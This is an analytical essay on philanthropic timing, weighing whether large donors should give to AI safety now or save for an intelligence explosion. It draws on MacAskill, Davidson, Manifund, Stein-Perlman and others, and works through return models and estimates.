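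Carol N (2026) replied a week later in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, writing for Manifund, a charitable funding platform that had seen the draft. According to the reply, MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of her current budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund thinks it should be more like 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with $10 billion, that is about $150 million a year by MacAskill's estimate and $0.9 to $1.5 billion a year by Manifund's. For comparison, AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion in total in 2026.

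### Why wait for the explosion

Giving away 5 percent by the end of 2029 means spending about 1.5 percent a year. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedules involve spending 5 to 35 percent a year, but money is useless once AGI arrives. MacAskill and Davidson reject that assumption and argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems can do the work and people can still affect the outcome.

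Their first reason is that investments could grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because share prices don't yet reflect what AI will do. Over five years, tenfold growth is 58 percent a year and hundredfold growth is 151 percent. Giving to AI safety has recently grown by about 60 percent a year, so under logarithmic returns, waiting would not quite be justified at 58 percent but easily would be at 151 percent.

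Hundredfold growth is hard for companies that are already huge. Anthropic, which listed at $1.5 trillion, would have to be worth $150 trillion, or about 30 percent of the world's current wealth if that is roughly $500 trillion. One reader of the reply also objected that anyone who could easily get such returns should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

Share prices could also collapse. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited Claude's estimate of 10 percent and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest safety funders depend heavily on AI shares, so a crash would make them all poorer at once. If other people's giving fell by 80 percent, under logarithmic returns each dollar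 a donor had kept out of AI shares would do five times as much good. Another respondent suggested that funding may matter much less after such a crash, presumably because the danger would be further off.

The second reason to wait is labour. A foundation that wants to spend $10 billion today has to find people to judge grants, and the charities it funds have to hire and train staff. AI systems that could fully replace those people would remove this constraint. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let an aligned AI run her foundation.

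AI would also make anything that consists mostly of thinking cheaper relative to land, energy or machinery. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. A donor could hire AI systems to research biological defence, information security, what happens inside AI models, and neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics. She could also help to prevent superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being limited to a small elite.

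They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and diminishing returns may explain why. If one donor added $10 billion to the $1.6 billion that AI safety nonprofits receive this year, she would use up the best opportunities herself. Under logarithmic returns, her money would do 32 percent as much good per dollar as a gift of $10,000. A small donor doesn't have this problem, so she gains less by spreading her giving over time.

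### What could go wrong with waiting

MacAskill and Davidson themselves object that new donors may crowd out a donor who saves, that a richer world may offer her worse opportunities, and that her values may drift while she waits. They discuss giving control of the money irrevocably to independent foundations with written constitutions, which would stop her from changing her mind. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a Forethought episode from October, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider handing much of their philanthropy to other people.

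Spending too fast is also risky, since easy money can attract grifters or distort a field. This favours waiting only if the donor could spend the money more carefully later.

MacAskill's biggest worry is that the whole argument may fail because learning to give on a large scale takes a series of steps in the real world. Suppose a foundation needs four rounds of making grants, waiting six months for results and adjusting its strategy before it can spend $10 billion well. If it starts when a one-year explosion begins, it will finish only two rounds by the end, however many AI systems it hires.

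An article in Forethought's newsletter gives a related reason for caution. During the explosion, companies will train AI mainly to improve AI, so at first they will lack data on how to do most real-world jobs. The author still expects AI to need no more data than people do to learn these jobs. If so, the delay may be short, but even a few months would be a large part of a one-year explosion.

MacAskill accepts that some spending can't wait. He thinks current opportunities can absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best use of money now is often to prepare for giving more, and faster, during the explosion. He and Davidson also make an exception for projects with long lead times. A commenter on the Manifund reply added two examples, growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter wanted both done well before AGI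 because they expected the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around that time.

### Manifund's reply and its trillion-dollar example

Manifund mainly objects that other people's giving will grow faster than the saver's investments. Donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, and the founders and staff of AI companies have committed money that they can't yet give away. High returns on AI shares therefore make these other donors richer too.

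In the reply's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If she invests the money in AI shares instead, it grows to $10 billion, but another $100 billion a year of giving, also held in AI shares, grows to $1 trillion a year. Her share falls from 50 percent to 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If her impact is proportional to her share, as Manifund assumes, waiting makes her gift one-fiftieth as good. With logarithmic returns the loss is slightly larger, because adding $1 billion to $1 billion now is worth ln(2), or 0.69, and adding $10 billion to $1 trillion later is worth ln(1.01), or 0.01.

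The donor's loss comes entirely from donors who aren't giving yet. The tenfold return doesn't affect it, because if nobody's money grew, she would have $1 billion out of $101 billion, which is the same 1 percent.

The example probably exaggerates that loss. In May, Ransohoff estimated that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, the Associated Press reports. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses a figure of about $40 billion, calls its inputs highly uncertain, and says it would increase American charitable giving by less than 10 percent. Using $40 billion instead of $100 billion raises the saver's later share to 2.4 percent.

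The example also seems to compare funding for AI safety now with all philanthropy later. A donor with $1 billion can provide about half of this year's funding for AI safety, but far less than half of all philanthropy, and much of the later trillion would go to health, education or animals. If AI safety donors spend a tenth of Stein-Perlman's $105 billion each year, they will give $10.5 billion a year in today's money, or $105 billion after tenfold growth. The saver's $10 billion would then be 8.7 percent of the total. Under logarithmic returns, spending now would still achieve more than waiting, but about 8 times as much instead of 70.

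Manifund also objects to who would be in charge. To Carol N, waiting until AI is much better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. People could instead use today's AI for good while they still have power over it. Anthropic's August tests of AI researchers showed that some of this is already possible.

Giving now should also create better giving opportunities within one to five years. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors learn by evaluating their earlier grants. Manifund therefore sees little difference between ordinary giving and the preparation that MacAskill recommends. If a field can at most triple its useful spending each year, it needs 4.2 years to grow from $100 million to $10 billion, but 2.1 years if it starts from $1 billion. This is a strong reason to give early if people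 are still doing most of the work in 2030, but a weak one if AI can staff an organisation almost immediately.

Finally, Manifund thinks donors can find far more to fund than a few hundred million dollars' worth of projects a year. Its largest example is elections, on which it expects Americans to spend $20 billion in 2026 and probably more in 2028. Wise leaders would be very valuable during an intelligence explosion, but the amount spent on elections doesn't show that more money would do much good. Another $1 billion would raise 2026 spending by only 5 percent, and donors can't use money they have already put into charities to pay for campaigns.

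### Cheaper labour and the value of a saved dollar

AI workers might do a hundred times as much research per dollar as people do now. This is a reason to save, but a weaker one than it seems, because everyone else's money would also buy a hundred times as much research.

Let X be the total that everyone spends on a problem during the explosion, and q the amount of work each dollar buys compared with today. The total work is qX. If returns are logarithmic, its value is

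k × ln(qX) = k × ln(q) + k × ln(X),

where k is a constant. Differentiating with respect to X gives the value of an extra dollar, k/X. The price of labour has disappeared. The donor's dollar buys q times as much work, but each unit of work is worth 1/q as much because people have done q times more of it. Cheap AI labour makes the world better off by k × ln(q), but it doesn't make a saved dollar any more valuable.

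Now suppose that the value of the work is k × (qX)^a, with a between 0 and 1. An extra dollar is worth

k × a × q^a × X^(a−1).

This time q stays in the formula. If a is 0.5 and labour becomes 100 times cheaper, each saved dollar does ten times as much good. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, cheaper labour makes a saved dollar less valuable, because the AI systems that other people hire will already have done most of the useful work.

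To compare saving with giving now, let R be the growth of the donor's investments and g the growth of everyone else's yearly spending. A dollar saved does

R × q^a / g^(1−a)

times as much good as a dollar given today. As a approaches zero, this becomes R/g, the rule for logarithmic returns. The table uses tenfold investment growth and labour that is 100 times cheaper, and treats the donor as small compared with everyone else.

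| Returns | Others' spending grows 10 times | Grows 66 times | Grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| a = 0.3 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| a = 0.5 | 32 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Saving is better if a is above | 0 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

In the first column, other donors' spending grows only because their investments do. The second column compares $105 billion a year for AI safety with today's $1.6 billion. The third uses Manifund's example, in which other people's giving rises from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Even then, saving is better under square-root returns, so Manifund's argument depends on returns diminishing quickly during the explosion as well as on a large wave of new donors.

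Nobody has measured a for donors who hire AI, and the evidence about human work suggests values from near zero to near 1. Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern for new fields corresponds to a = 0.5, and the logarithmic pattern for mature fields to a value near zero. Cook guessed 0.3 for spending on AI safety research, though he was estimating how much research a year's money produces, not how much good the research does. Hazell thought impact per dollar stayed about the same while his team's giving more than tripled, which would put a close to 1 over that range. Stein-Perlman guessed that doubling yearly spending halves the effect of the next dollar, which would put a close to zero.

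MacAskill and Davidson's point about hiring is a claim that the exponent *a* will rise. If *a* is 0.3, a foundation that spends ten times as much in a year does only twice as much good. If AI workers raised *a* to 0.9, the foundation would do eight times as much. MacAskill's worry about learning in the real world is a reason to think *a* would stay low.

The formulas so far assume that returns on later work diminish separately from returns on work people fund today. If AI instead continues the same research, both kinds of work add to one total. Suppose donors spend $10 billion on human researchers before the explosion and $100 billion on AI researchers during it, and the AI researchers are 100 times cheaper. The AI work is then equivalent to $10 trillion of human work. If returns are logarithmic in the total, a dollar spent during the explosion does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent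 today, even before counting investment growth.

Even with cheap AI labour, a saved dollar is still worth almost exactly 1/X. But a dollar spent today is worth less than before, because it pays for a tiny part of something AI will do anyway. A large donor could therefore save the money she would have spent on problems that AI can take over, and spend now on work that AI can't do later or that has to come first.

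### Stein-Perlman's three estimates

Stein-Perlman compares giving now with two ways of using money later. He measures the value of each in units, where one unit is as good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one in a million.

| Use of $1 million in today's money | Units |
|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits now | 1.5 |
| AI labour during the explosion | 0.4, or perhaps 1 with better investing |
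| Claims on resources after the explosion | 0.5 |

Buying AI labour here means buying computing power, mainly to run AI systems that do safety research but also for experiments. Buying claims on resources means using wealth to gain control over distant galaxies, so that someone uses them well. He thinks this will probably be impossible, but would be valuable enough to consider anyway.

All three figures are for the next million dollars, and those for later spending already include investment growth. Nonprofits have the highest figure, but they can't absorb all the money. If returns are logarithmic in yearly spending, their figure falls from 1.5 to 0.4, the same as AI labour's, once their budgets reach 3.75 times the present level, or about $6 billion a year. If better investments raise AI labour's figure to 1, the two are equal at $2.4 billion a year. Stein-Perlman thinks AI labour would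 remain a good use of tens of billions of dollars, and says that if he controlled all AI safety philanthropy, he would probably spend most of it on AI labour.

He calls the figures for AI labour and later resources unstable, and they depend heavily on investment returns. He expects AI companies to grow from 4 percent of the world's wealth to 60 percent, which would make an average AI investor's share of that wealth 15 times larger. He thinks the share of an investor who borrowed money, made excellent choices and paid no taxes could grow 400-fold in expectation. The figure of 0.5 for later resources assumes 150-fold growth, and would fall to 0.05 with the average investor's 15-fold growth.

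Commenters gave reasons to expect less than 150-fold growth. Borrowing raises the risk of losing everything if the forecast is even slightly wrong. Part of the 60 percent may also belong to new companies whose shares outsiders can't buy until most of the growth is over.

### Whether the money will still buy anything

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in remarks that a reader copied into the comments on the reply. He argues that money will do far less good later, whatever happens. By then, humanity may be dead or have lost control, and if things are going well, funding will be plentiful and the best chances to help will have passed. He accepts that donors may hedge between possible futures but opposes investing in AI, which he thinks would, if anything, bring the danger sooner.

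Mowshowitz's argument leaves out the period in which MacAskill and Davidson want to spend, when AI can do the research and the outcome is still undecided. Cotra expects this period to last about a year by default. If it lasts only a few weeks, or if people can't tell that it has begun, Mowshowitz is right about donors who want to prevent a takeover. A slower intelligence explosion helps donors who save, because it gives them more time to see what works and buy it.

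Even during that period the donor needs someone to sell her computing power. AI companies may want all of it for their own research, and governments may restrict who can use it. Prices may also rise. Suppose the computing power to run one AI worker costs $17,000 a year, and the worker can do the job of someone who earns $250,000. At that price she gets about 15 times as much work per dollar as she would from a person, but other buyers will bid the price up, and at $250,000 she gets no advantage. Shares in companies that own or make the chips would protect her from part of this rise.

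Her property also has to remain hers. In the February 2025 thread *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, one participant guessed that capital most likely won't be useful later, and so favoured giving faster. In a July episode of Forethought's podcast, however, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong argued that most of the standard reasons for markets and democracy still hold after transformative AI. They thought it might be better to auction resources in space than to divide them equally, which would suit a donor with a large fund. But they favour using taxes and transfers to remedy inequality, and a government that taxed AI fortunes heavily would take much of her savings. They also worry that AI could strengthen autocracies by replacing the officials and soldiers whose loyalty rulers now need.

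Together, these risks can more than halve the expected value of saving. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people are still in control when the donor wants to spend. If they are, there is a 70 percent chance that she still has her money, and if she has it, a 70 percent chance that she can buy enough computing power. The chance that all three conditions hold is then 39 percent. Multiplying the figures in the earlier table by 0.39 lowers the one for a = 0.3 and 66-fold growth from 2.1 to 0.8, so giving now becomes better. Under square-root returns, saving remains better in all three columns, though in Manifund's example its advantage shrinks from 3.2 to 1.2.

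### Preventing a catastrophe or improving what follows

Carol N traced the disagreement with Mowshowitz to a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, possible futures vary so much in value that aiming for the best ones matters much more than preventing extinction. Someone who agrees has less to fear from waiting, and may see more clearly how to influence the long-term future once the explosion has begun. MacAskill's October conversation with Taylor fits this reading, since it covers challenges beyond AI takeover and how to spend money after superintelligence exists.

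A rough calculation with Stein-Perlman's units shows how much the aim matters. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, $1 million is 2 billionths of it, and after 150-fold growth the donor's share is 0.3 millionths. Let v be the value of an average future without a takeover, where 1 is the best achievable future, and suppose that wealth buys an equal share of all resources. The donor uses her share as well as possible, so it is worth 1 per unit instead of v. If p is the chance that humans keep control and wealth can buy resources in this way, she adds p × 0.3 × (1−v) millionths to the value of the future. Lowering the risk of takeover by one in a million adds v millionths. In Stein-Perlman's units, the resources are therefore worth

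p × 0.3 × (1−v)/v.

For AI that arrives in 2027, Taylor put v at 0.21 and MacAskill put it at 0.044. Taylor's figure gives 1.1 × p, so buying resources would be worth less than the 1.5 units from today's nonprofits even if it were certain to be possible. MacAskill's figure gives 6.5 × p, which is more than 1.5 if p is above 23 percent. If the donor's share achieves only half of the possible improvement, that threshold rises to 46 percent.

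Work done now can also improve the future, and the 1.5 figure measures only what nonprofits achieve by present standards of AI safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts agreements on outer space, which could decide whether anyone can buy distant resources and on what terms. A donor who saves everything for the auction will have no influence on whether it is held.
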